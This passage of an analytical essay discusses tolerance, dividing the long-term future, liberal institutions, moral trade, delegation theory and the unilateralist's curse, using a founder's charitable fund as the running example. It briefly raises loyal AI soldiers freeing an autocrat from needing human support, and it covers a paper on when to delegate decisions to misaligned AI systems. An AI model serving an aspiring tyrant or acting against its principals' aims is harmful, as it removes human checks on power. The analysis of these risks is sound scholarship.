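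Carlsmith tests this with an imaginary sect that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulous about the law, but they mainly want to spend their money making paperclips, which they store in their back gardens and warehouses. He can't see an important difference between them and people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. He thinks that if they aren't breaking laws or hurting anyone, a liberal should leave them alone and expect the same in return.

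This tolerance has limits. Nobody may torture a child in their own living room, and Carlsmith thinks some atrocities inside a country justify crossing its border. These exceptions usually protect someone whose own boundaries are being violated. He expects harder cases if people become able to create suffering digital minds on a home computer. But a ban on torture is far narrower than a general permission to take over whatever someone else is wasting. The more differences in values a society accepts as grounds for force, the more it has to choose between constant fighting and making everybody think alike.

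### When the paperclip-lovers own most things

A small sect is easy to tolerate, but in a harder version of the example, its members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. Their work makes other people richer and healthier, and they never cheat, but their numbers and their share of the world's capital grow until they have more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will go on respecting everyone's rights. Other people will have secure and, by today's standards, very ample room for love and art, while the sect turns most of the future's resources into paperclips.

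Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that roughly twenty billion galaxies are within reach, and he would much rather see them full of joy and understanding. But he denies that it would be anything like a massacre. Distant galaxies aren't ours, so he compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle empty land. He could compete with the sect for the galaxies, but he wouldn't have the right to use force that he has against an invader, and he would be the aggressor if he attacked the sect to prevent the waste.

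That verdict is hard to accept for anyone who believes that value is fragile, because they may have to let nearly all of it be lost rather than break the rules. Carlsmith accepts this partly because some mistakes can't be undone once they're discovered. He imagines someone whose mother is drowning and who stops to ask a genie for the right decision. The genie correctly answers that he should have saved his mother, who has just drowned. Similarly, someone who seized the world to work out what to do with it might discover that she should never have seized it.

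The example also depends on everybody knowing that the sect will keep its word. Real neighbours of a group about to become all-powerful could only guess whether it would, and if they guessed that it wouldn't, they would have a reason to attack while they still could. Whether attacking would be wise depends on what they would lose in the fight.

### Seizing everything or taking a tenth

Suppose ten equally strong groups can either divide the future's resources equally or fight until one of them owns everything. Fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each group has a one in ten chance of winning the remaining 80%, so it can expect 8% of the original resources from fighting, compared with 10% from sharing.

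This result holds even if value is very fragile. If each group thinks the other nine will do nothing worthwhile with their shares, sharing still gives it 10% for its own purposes, while fighting gives it 8%. So a person could accept the fragility claim in the argument for trusting only oneself and still have good reason not to grab power.

A group gains by fighting if *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than the share it would otherwise get, where *p* is its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction the fight destroys. If the fight destroys a fifth, a group offered a tenth gains by fighting once its chance of winning is above 12.5%, so even a modest advantage can upset an equal split among ten groups. A group with a 60% chance expects 48% from fighting, while each of the other nine has a chance of about 4.4% and expects about 3.6%. Peace is still possible, because everybody does better than they would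 in a war if the strong group takes 55% and the others get 5% each. But those shares depend on strength and have little to do with fairness.

The calculation also changes if the value of resources isn't proportional to their amount. Some groups may need most of the universe to achieve much of what they want. If a tenth of everything is worth only 2% as much to such a group as the whole, and the 80% left after a war is worth 80% as much, the group does better by fighting. But if a group has modest wants, so that a tenth gives it 60% of all it could want and 80% gives it 95%, it has almost no reason to fight.

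| Case | Value of an equal share | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal groups | 10% | 8% |
| One group has a 60% chance of winning | 10% | 48% |
| A tenth is worth 2% of the whole | 2% | 8% |
| A tenth is worth 60% of the whole | 60% | 9.5% |

The founder might worry more about harm than waste. Suppose she leads one of the ten groups, and the others, through factory farming, do half as much harm with their resources as she would do good with the same amount. An equal split is then worth 10% − 45% = −35% to her, while a war that destroys a fifth of everything, including the farms, is worth −28%. A real war would also cause a great deal of suffering, so this is hardly an argument for one. But it suggests why people who tolerate others wasting resources on paperclips won't tolerate them using resources for torture.

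These calculations leave out the advantage of surprise. If the group that strikes first has a 30% chance of winning, it expects 24%, so it has a reason to strike before the others do. An equal division lasts only if something stops every group from striking first.

### Markets, elections and lasting disagreement

Liberal institutions are the usual way to keep any one person's judgement from being decisive. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that markets, with democratic governments to correct their failures, are the best system for the far future too, even if AI transforms the economy and people settle other star systems. Goldstein and Salib consider which institutions are most likely to lead to better futures, without trying to say what the best future would contain. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who was right that wages were under pressure and capital was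 concentrating, but didn't foresee that democracies would respond with the welfare state.

That's an encouraging precedent, but it's only one. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith warned that a hundred years of data about which political arrangements compete best may provide little evidence about the full range of possible arrangements.

The first argument for markets is that they draw on knowledge no planner has. Much of this knowledge is scattered among millions of people who couldn't put it into words, but who reveal it through the choices they make when they face real prices. Goldstein and Salib accept that an advanced AI could process far more information than a Soviet planner, but doubt that it could get this knowledge without offering people those choices. Markets also move resources towards whoever will pay most for them, and reward invention. They can go wrong,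 for example when a factory doesn't pay for the damage its smoke does to its neighbours, but a government can tax the smoke.

They expect one argument for democracy to weaken. Large electorates may now judge better than individuals because voters' errors partly cancel out, but this will matter less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. They think the arguments about incentives will last longer. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins to spend in a country of 1,000 people. If ten supporters can keep him in office, he can give them 100 coins each. If he needs 501, he can give them only about two each, so he'll please them more by spending all 1,000 coins on a road worth five coins to each person.

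Elections can also make promises believable. In a model that Goldstein and Salib take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite that fears revolution would promise to share its wealth. The poor know the elite will be tempted to stop sharing once the danger passes, so they may revolt anyway. If the elite gives them the vote, which is hard to take back, they can rely on future taxes to share the wealth. The neighbours of the paperclip-lovers have the same problem and would be wise to get the sect to accept constitutional limits before it became dominant.

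The argument from error correction requires much less of voters than the argument from their combined wisdom. They don't need to know which policy is best, only to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result peacefully because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think this way of correcting errors will become more valuable as the future gets harder to predict and as rulers live longer. The argument also fits the founder's divided draft, since her second body can block a harmful project without knowing what the fund should do instead. But someone with a vote has to notice the error. Voters feel a recession at once, whereas farmed pigs can't vote, so the worst mistakes about them could last through many elections.

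Goldstein and Salib also defend democracy as a way of living with reasonable pluralism, in which thoughtful people keep holding different moral views. Voting gives each group some influence, legislatures work out compromises, and rights stop majorities from overriding minorities. They expect this to matter more if the future contains enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, with a wider range of aims and more dangerous weapons.

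Goldstein and Salib also have some hope that public argument will improve people's values. MacAskill worries that people would avoid unwelcome moral truths, but they reply that avoidance has drawbacks over the long run. A visionary who retreats to the desert keeps his beliefs pure but may die without followers, while an evangelist who talks to everyone gains followers but risks being persuaded himself. They admit that this favours the truth only if open discussion favours true views over those that merely spread most easily.

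Their main case doesn't depend on moral progress, though, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even when nobody in them is trying to do good. Carlsmith assumes the opposite, that good futures need some powerful agents who care about good things. Answering a question after his talk, he pointed out that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. Two unconscious machines, one making staples and the other paperclips, could trade very profitably with each other. Goldstein and Salib concede that bad values would be more worrying if welfare consists of pleasure or friendship rather than satisfied preferences. From the founder's point of view that's a large concession, because pigs have nothing to spend, so their suffering affects a market only as far as people with money care about it.

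### Two hundred years of thinking first

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what is valuable, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib call proposals like this faint-hearted liberalism, because they sound liberal but may need illiberal means. An economy that grows 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish the debate before everything changed would have to prevent that growth. It might also have to ban space settlement and the development of AI. If a long reflection would leave people free to trade, invent and argue, liberal societies have already been holding one for centuries, and it's unclear what the proposal would add.

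A superintelligent AI might do millions of years of reflecting in an hour. But if it reached conclusions that most people rejected, society would have to either force everyone to follow them or let the AI argue its case like anybody else. Goldstein and Salib prefer to let it argue, though they suspect it wouldn't persuade many people.

The point about growth is weaker against a pause that covers only irreversible steps, because people could get much richer on Earth while nobody was allowed to claim another galaxy. But somebody would have to enforce the ban, and anyone who broke it might gain a permanent lead. Goldstein and Salib's proposal faces a similar difficulty. They favour clear property rights in space, even for whoever arrives first, and trust later trade to spread the benefits. They note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But a government broke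 up Standard Oil, and it could do so because the company was within its reach.

They also criticise MacAskill's suggestion that we should aim for a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible future. Suppose a small group of good people could try to end democracy and steer society to that halfway level, with a 20% chance of success, while a liberal society would certainly reach 45% of the best feasible value. The expected value of seizing power is only 10% (0.2 × 50%), but someone who cared only about reaching the threshold might still choose it, because the liberal society never gets there.

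These numbers are invented, and the answer would change if the group were more than 90% likely to succeed. So the argument against a benevolent seizure of power depends on how often people who take power for good reasons go on to use it well, which is a historical question.

### One galaxy for some and the rest for others

People who disagree can often do better than dividing everything equally. Forethought's essay on convergence describes moral trade, in which people make exchanges that each thinks will make the world better. If one person cares a lot about recycling and another about litter, the first can stop littering in return for the second starting to recycle, without either changing their mind.

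MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to the universe. Suppose most people want a good society of a familiar kind, while a minority are classical utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. There are twenty billion galaxies to divide, so the utilitarians would give up a tiny fraction of what they want, and the majority would give up almost nothing it cares about. Other groups could share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both.

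Trade achieves much less between groups that each want as many galaxies as they can get, since whatever one gains the other loses. Similar values can make this worse. Worshippers of two rival gods, for example, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in the same act. Goldstein and Salib answer that such groups could still gain by specialising. One might work on propulsion and the other on computers, so that both could reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. They would then have more galaxies to divide, but neither would value the other's share any more than before.

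The rules also affect who can trade. A majority might ban something that it hardly cares about but that a minority values enormously. If only a few people hold power, it may be that none of them shares the minority's view, and then the minority has nothing to bargain with.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats, which had already caused trouble for Yudkowsky's parliament. Someone who doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat many of them unless a person who does care pays him. Whether she pays or refuses, she will probably think the world is worse than if he had never existed. Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage, because harm may take fewer resources to produce than good. Suppose 1% of resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit does fifty times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. Total value then falls from 100 to 99 − 50 = 49.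 People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked closely into threats and aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. The founder could publish a rule that forbids her trustees from ever paying a blackmailer, so that a blackmailer who believed it would have nothing to gain. An unamendable clause is better for this than trustees who are free to judge each case, because those trustees might well pay to spare the animals in front of them. But a blackmailer who doubted the clause might hurt some animals to test it.

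### Whether good values can compete

Laws against threats and theft are useless if nobody can enforce them. Carlsmith thinks a boundary holds either because of hard power or because the people who could cross it have scruples. Liberal societies have had some advantages in gaining hard power. Many European scientists, some of them German, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis, and he suspects this had a lot to do with which side was nicer to live with. But many of the practical benefits of cooperation depend on the parties being roughly equal in strength.

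In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a summary of an interview with Goldstein and Salib, the two worry that loyal AI officials and soldiers could free an autocrat from needing human supporters. The ruler with 1,000 coins would then not need to please even ten courtiers, so he'd have no reason to build the road. This would remove much of the incentive that makes democracy work, so people who wanted to keep power divided would have to prevent anyone from acquiring such an army.

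Even without a tyrant, free competition might favour people who care only about winning. Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from wasteful races that everybody would like to stop. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, and rival settlers of space might all prefer not to burn resources to go faster. He is fairly optimistic that better technology for making commitments will help such rivals reach an agreement, since they would all gain from one.

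He worries more about agents he compares to locusts, which want growth and consumption for their own sake. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that people with good values can copy whatever a rival does and use what they gain differently. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maker can do the same things until the end, when one creates happiness and the other makes paperclips. But if burning up a whole galaxy got you to the next one 1% faster, the utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both refuse, because they want to use the galaxy for something else. The locust would do it every time, and nobody could persuade it to stop by offering it something better, because consuming the galaxy is what it wants. Good agents may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie, having fragile human bodies to protect, or stopping to think.

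The founder can see a mild version of this in her own fund. If it earns 5% a year and spends 4% on relieving suffering, it grows by 1%. A rival fund that starts at the same size and reinvests everything will be more than 2,300 times as large after 200 years. Her trustees could also postpone all their spending, but then the fund would help no one until somebody decided to start spending. As long as the law protects small funds from large ones, hers can go on doing good even though it is much smaller.

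Locusts are dangerous mainly if they can take what other people have. A commenter on the talk thinks defence is about 80% likely to be easier than attack in space, so letting locusts spread unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He adds that a locust world might not be completely empty, since its inhabitants would need enough intelligence to build spaceships, and any intelligent creature that can reflect on itself may be conscious. But he thinks such a world could easily be very bad.

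The obvious remedy is to forbid anyone to create such agents, or to limit how fast anyone may expand, reproduce or arm. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, and recalls the myth of Cronus, who ate his children to keep them from overthrowing him. An authority that could stop every locust could also stop much else, and people who hoped for careful restraint might get stagnation or tyranny. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locusts. So people who divide power may need a fairly strong common authority to keep it divided, and some way of controlling that authority.

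### Whose boundaries count

Nobody can choose the rules without making moral judgements, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that liberalism is neutral. Rules that let people do what they like with their property leave a farmer free to treat his pigs as he likes, while rules that protect any creature that can suffer would count his treatment of them as a violation. The founder and the trustee who thinks that animal pain counts for nothing would therefore disagree about these rules for the same reason that they disagree about the charter. Carlsmith lists other questions that his position leaves open, such as how people come to own things and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. He is unusually willing to extend tolerance to AI systems that may not be conscious, and admits that he would then need a criterion other than consciousness for who deserves it.

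Goldstein and Salib run into the same problem over voting. If every AI had a vote, somebody could win an election by manufacturing millions of AIs that shared their opinions. They suggest excluding AIs that merely do a particular person's bidding, capping AIs' total share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. An ordinary majority could repeal such rules just when they were most needed, so a constitution would have to contain many of them. But then the people who drafted the constitution would be deciding for their successors, and would have to answer Jefferson's objection.

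Good rules also can't ensure that the things worth protecting survive. Carlsmith points out that everyone could respect property and obey the law while conscious creatures gradually lost out in the market and disappeared. Somebody has to want love and joy to continue, and have enough power to make that happen.

The founder also makes a large choice when she writes the divided draft, because she has to specify what happens if the two bodies disagree. Under the current draft, the aims change only if both agree, so a single body that shared her view could indefinitely keep the fund working to relieve suffering. She could instead make the aims lapse every 19 years unless both bodies renewed them. Then a single body that thought animal pain unimportant could end the work on animals.

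## When it is better to delegate to someone one cannot control

Under any of the three drafts, people the founder can't correct will have to decide something, if only which medicines to buy. Delegating here means giving someone the power to decide without keeping a veto. The founder gains from knowledge her trustees have and she lacks, but she loses if their goals differ from hers. Economists and philosophers have worked out when the gain is larger than the loss, but their answers depend on assumptions that don't always fit her case.

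### A reserve to spend once

Suppose the founder sets aside a reserve for the fund to spend all at once, in the year when it will do the most good. She knows only that the best year is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next century. Call the start of the century 0 and the end 1, so that 0.2 means twenty years in. If the best time is *s* and the fund spends the money at *a*, the loss is (*a* − *s*)². A miss of twenty years is therefore four times as bad as a miss of ten.

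If she has to fix the date now, she should choose the middle of the century, which gives her an average loss of 1/12. A trustee could work out the right year exactly, but he enjoys running a large fund, so he always spends the money too late by some amount *b*, and his loss is always *b*². She should let him decide if *b*² is less than 1/12, which means that *b* is below about 0.29, or 29 years. Her own choice would typically miss by that much.

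It's more realistic to assume both make forecasting errors. Suppose her forecasts are typically off by 20 years, early as often as late, and his are typically off by 10 years before his bias is added. Her average loss is 0.2², or 0.04, and his is *b*² + 0.1². He does better if *b*² is below 0.03, so she can now accept a bias of only about 17 years. If he knew no more than she did, she couldn't accept any bias. Being unsure which way he leans doesn't help her, because a trustee who is equally likely to be 20 years early or 20 years late gives her the same average loss as one who is always 20 years late.

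The squared loss is forgiving about small misses. Suppose instead that the money is useless unless the fund spends it close enough to the right year, perhaps because it has to stop an epidemic. If the founder again knows nothing about the date and the trustee can forecast it exactly, his bias matters much more:

| The money is useless if the fund misses by more than | Her chance of success if she fixes the date | Largest fixed bias she can accept |
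|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 40% | 20 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2% | 1 year |

If value is fragile, her situation is like the last row, and a trustee who is always two years late is no use to her. But she would fail 98% of the time if she decided herself, because she can trust her own values and still not know which acts would serve them. Fragility makes both choices worse, and it favours keeping the decision only if she is fairly sure that the trustee's bias is too large. Suppose she knows only that his error is equally likely to be anything from 30 years early to 30 years late. He then has a 3.3% chance of acting within a year of the right date, which is better than her 2%.

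### Advice, a free hand or a deadline

While she is alive, the founder could keep the decision and ask the trustee for advice, but he has a reason to exaggerate. If she believed whatever he said, he would add 20 years to his forecast and get the date he wanted. If she then subtracted 20 years, he would add 40. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without penalty and that nobody can check. With a bias of 20 years, he can credibly tell her only whether the right year falls in the first ten years or later. She would then spend the money in year 5 or year 55, with an average loss of 0.061, compared with 0.04 if she let him decide.

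Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that someone who needs a decision does better to hand it to a better-informed agent than to ask for his advice, provided that their interests don't conflict too much relative to her uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that a biased adviser distorts information much more than a biased decision-maker distorts the decision.

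In 1984 the economist Bengt Holmström studied a compromise in which the agent may choose freely within limits. In the example of the reserve, the best limit is a deadline at 1 − *b*, so a trustee who tends to be 20 years late must spend the money by year 80. He can still use his knowledge before then, but he can no longer wait until year 110. The average loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, which is lower than it would be without a deadline.

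| Trustee's bias | She fixes the date | She takes his advice | He has a free hand | He has a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 20 years | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 30 years | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 40 years | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

If she can set a deadline, she can accept his bias as long as it is below 50 years. If his bias is larger, the best deadline is the middle of the century, which leaves him nothing to decide.

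Dessein found that people who delegate but keep a veto usually do worse than if they had delegated outright, unless the conflict of interest with the agent is extreme. An agent who expects a veto proposes whatever will get past it, so his proposals reveal less of what he knows. A deadline doesn't have this drawback, because it stays the same whatever the agent says.

These results assume that she knows his bias and that he knows everything relevant. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that if the size or direction of the conflict depends on facts only the agent can see, either advice or delegation may be better. People may also be more honest than the theory assumes.

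Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in the laboratory. A manager had three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations they wanted the same project, but in the fourth they wanted opposite things. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let the worker choose from a list that the manager had shortened. With the experiment's payoffs and a 60% chance that interests agree, a manager who lets the worker choose any project can expect 60 points. Removing the project the worker would want in the fourth situation raises this to 70, but leaving only the project the manager would want in that situation lowers it to 64.

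The managers who delegated did shorten the list more when a conflict was more likely. Workers who sent messages almost always told the truth when interests agreed and mostly distorted it when interests conflicted. Advice therefore conveyed more information than the simplest version of the theory predicts, perhaps because a few managers took messages at face value, which made honesty worthwhile for other workers.

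The founder won't be there to take anyone's advice in a hundred years, so her charter has to use limits. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) studied a situation rather like hers, in which one lasting principal deals with a series of short-lived agents. They found that when the agents' biases are small, it is best to let each agent decide freely up to a threshold.

All these calculations assume that the trustee's choice changes with the facts. A trustee who thinks that animal pain doesn't matter would spend nothing on animals, whatever he learned about them, so his knowledge of pigs doesn't help the founder when he divides the money between animals and people. She would do better to set that division herself, even if she knows none of the facts, and let him choose the medicines.

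### Power of attorney

The economists assume that the trustee knows the answer, but real experts are often unsure, and some are also unsure how good their own judgement is. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to such an expert if you would rather have any decision made using the expert's opinions than using your own. It compares this to giving the expert power of attorney.

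Suppose the founder thinks there is a 50% chance that fish feel pain. She expects a biologist who studies the question to end up 90% sure that they do if they do, and 20% sure if they don't. A project to protect fish is worth 10 to her if fish feel pain and −10 if they don't, because the money would be wasted. By her own estimate, the project is worth 0 on average. But the biologist would approve it only if fish do feel pain, so leaving the decision to him is worth 5 on average. He will be closer to the truth than she is in either case, so she should let him settle any decision that depends on this question.

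Dorst and colleagues show that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. It requires that, whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should then be at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | expert's estimate of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*.

If the founder learned that the biologist expected a project to spare at least a thousand fish, she would have to expect at least a thousand too, but she wouldn't have to adopt his exact figure.

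You can trust an expert in this way on every yes-or-no question and still have reason not to let him decide for you. In one of their examples, there are three possibilities, and you think their chances are 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect it to lose 0.26. You trust the expert on every yes-or-no question, but he would take the bet whichever of his possible opinions he turned out to hold, so you would rather decide for yourself. Total trust rules this out because it also covers estimates of amounts, such as what a bet will pay.

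You also totally trust an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A reasonable measure is one on which people expect to do best by giving their honest estimate. Requiring this for every such measure is very demanding, but Dorst and colleagues note that you can defer to someone on a single subject. For example, you can let a weather forecaster make any decision that depends on tomorrow's rain without deferring to her on whether to throw out your bananas.

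An older principle, Reflection, required people to adopt whatever opinions the expert turned out to have. This leads to a contradiction if the expert is modest. Suppose the founder wants to follow whichever trustee understands animals best. That trustee is Ruth, but she is only 90% sure that she is the best judge. When the founder learns that Ruth is the best judge, she becomes certain of it, but Reflection requires her to adopt Ruth's 90%. Total trust avoids this problem because the founder can be more confident than Ruth about something Ruth thinks likely. She can therefore defer to people who doubt themselves, and she would probably want trustees who do.

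So far, the expert has used his own beliefs to pursue the founder's aims. Real trustees have aims of their own. A man with power of attorney, for example, may know exactly what a house is worth and still sell it cheaply to his cousin.

### When the aims differ

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues dropped the assumption of shared aims. They asked when people should delegate decisions to AI systems, but their reasoning also applies to trustees. In their framework, whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely his values match yours, and his reach, meaning the options open to him.

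Their main theorem is about delegating every decision. Suppose you learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. You should be willing to leave every decision to him only if he would then share all your preferences between possible acts, and you would never think one event more likely than another when he thinks it less likely. So you need near-perfect agreement in values as well as trust in his beliefs.

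The proof relies on one decision that would go wrong. If the founder knew what a certain trustee was like, she might prefer to spend a grant on hens where he would prefer people. She can then imagine a decision in which only that choice is at stake. She would expect to lose by leaving it to him, so she can't be willing to leave him every decision.

The theorem assumes that the agent and the person he might delegate to both maximise expected value, and that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and values. It also assumes that the possible decisions include every mixture of the available acts, so there is always one that counts against delegating. Without that last assumption, people can delegate despite a good deal of disagreement.

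In one of the paper's examples, you think there is an even chance of rain, and somebody will offer you a bet on it at a price you don't yet know. A forecaster will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. You think she is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if she says 60% and stay dry if she says 40%. At any price, you do at least as well by letting her decide as by relying on your present judgement. Yet if she said 60% and the bet cost 90 cents to win a dollar, you would want to take it and she would refuse.

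In another example, a difference in aims cancels an advantage in knowledge. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can learn one amount that isn't in the box before he decides. If he wanted exactly what she wants, she would average 2.33 by leaving the decision to him. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, and she doesn't know which. He therefore opens it too often or not often enough, and her average falls to 1.92. His knowledge would raise her average by 0.33, but his different aims lower it by 0.42, so she does slightly better by keeping the decision.

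An agent's reach, meaning the options open to him, can matter more than his knowledge or aims. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, and opening only the promising ones yields 0.67 on average. Bob can open those three and two better ones, which raises his average to 1.9. Even if he kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would gain by delegating, because she would get 0.9 on average. She should even delegate to somebody who is trying to harm her if the worst he can do is still better than the best she can do herself. But greater reach can also make things worse, because an agent with more options may have worse ones too.

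The founder's trustees will be able to do far more than she can. In a hundred years they may be able to buy medicines she can't imagine. This is a strong reason to let the trustee who doesn't care about animals choose treatments for people, because he and the founder want much the same thing there. But it isn't a reason to let him decide how much money the animals get, and future technology may give him new ways to do harm in farming.

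### Five people who can each act alone

Delegating to several people who can each act alone is risky even if all of them are well-meaning and competent. Suppose any of five trustees can release a genetically altered insect that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. All five hold back with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the insect is released 41% of the time. With twenty trustees, it is released 88% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, in which the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

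Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 as a reminder of home and for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse. If any of five people can block a good project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, somebody will block it 41% of the time. Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being wrong about any proposal, good or bad:

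| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named person | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does so well partly because the trustees' errors are independent. If all five had learned about insects from the same mistaken textbook, voting would hardly help.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. One is for people to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, but this takes time, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes sharing is also unsafe, because the act they disagree about is publishing dangerous information.

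A person acting alone can also allow for the unilateralist's curse in her own judgement. Her decision matters only if nobody else would act, and in that case everyone else probably thinks acting is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make her when the true values of projects and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if she estimates the project's value at more than 0.54, and with four, the threshold is about 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do such calculations in practice.

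*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that even people who can work out how often to act on their own opinion make many mistakes. Suppose fifteen people are each 75% likely to judge correctly whether to publish a risky paper that is equally likely to be harmful or useful. If everyone simply followed their own opinion, a harmful paper would come out 99% of the time. Everyone staying silent would also be a mistake, because their silence would then be no sign of what they thought. In the essay's model, it is best for each person who favours publication to go ahead only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper would then come out about 43% of the time, and a useful one would stay unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

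The third remedy is to let a group or an institution decide, and to go along with its decision even when one disagrees. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks, and in 1975 a conference at Asilomar set guidelines for the work. People who can't hold a vote can still ask themselves how one would go. But existing institutions may be biased, and national laws don't restrain other countries. It's also unclear who should vote. A vote among only those able to act leaves out the people who will suffer the consequences, as well as anyone who thought the project so bad that they never acquired the means to carry it out.

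Critics reply that conformity has a poor record. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what we now regard as progress began with mavericks acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that people in the past often deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right balance. This is a sensible reply, but it means that nobody can tell whether a group needs more conformity without first knowing whether it already defers too much or too little.

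The founder's successors face the curse even if they never serve together. Suppose the open draft lets each board give away the whole fund, and each of ten successive boards has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that it should. There is a 65% chance that one of them will give the fund away. Later boards can't outvote the one that made the mistake, because the money will be gone.

In the divided draft, both bodies must agree to a change of aims. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they will pass a bad change 1% of the time and block a good one 19% of the time. That is a reasonable trade-off if people can propose a good change again later but can't easily reverse a bad one. It looks worse if the fund is doing harm while a good change is blocked.

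### Being able to take the decision back

A mistake does less harm if somebody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible acts, though people may still waste money on undoing each other's work. Being able to change course later is also valuable in advance, which economists call option value, because it lets people delegate when a permanent handover would be too risky.

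The model of the reserve can show how much this is worth. Suppose the fund has to make ten separate decisions of that kind, and the founder doesn't know the trustee's bias, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The expected loss from each of his decisions is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13. That is worse than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding blind. But suppose she can see his bias after the first decision and then take the power back.

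| Arrangement | Expected loss over ten decisions |
|---|---|
| He decides all ten, whatever happens | 1.30 |
| She decides all ten blind | 0.83 |
| He decides the first, and she keeps him only if his bias is small | 0.55 |

She loses a little on the first decision by running the trial, but she gains much more on the other nine if he turns out to be good. This works only if he can't hide his bias during the trial and the first decision is small, because she can't learn much from a first mistake that destroys the fund. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people can learn from repeated trials whether to delegate, but they warn that this works less well as the stakes rise.

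The founder can't run a trial that lasts two centuries, so she has to give somebody else the power to end it. That could be a court, or the second body in the divided draft. She couldn't control either one, but it would only have to recognise a bad record. It should probably judge trustees at the end of a fixed term instead of approving each grant. Approving each grant would give it something close to the veto that Dessein warns about, and the trustees would start to choose projects that would look good to it.

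She can also limit what any board can do before someone stops it. If trustees may spend no more than 5% of the fund each year, a bad board with a five-year term can waste at most about 23% of it, ignoring investment returns. The same limit would stop a good board from spending half the fund on famine relief in an emergency, so she might allow larger grants if the second body agrees.

Some good projects also depend on promises that the fund can't take back. An animal sanctuary won't accept three hundred elderly cows if next year's trustees might stop paying for their food. The founder could let a board commit money for the animals' lifetimes, which would bind several later boards to that commitment but leave them free to refuse to fund another herd.

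## Evidence on people who keep decisions to themselves

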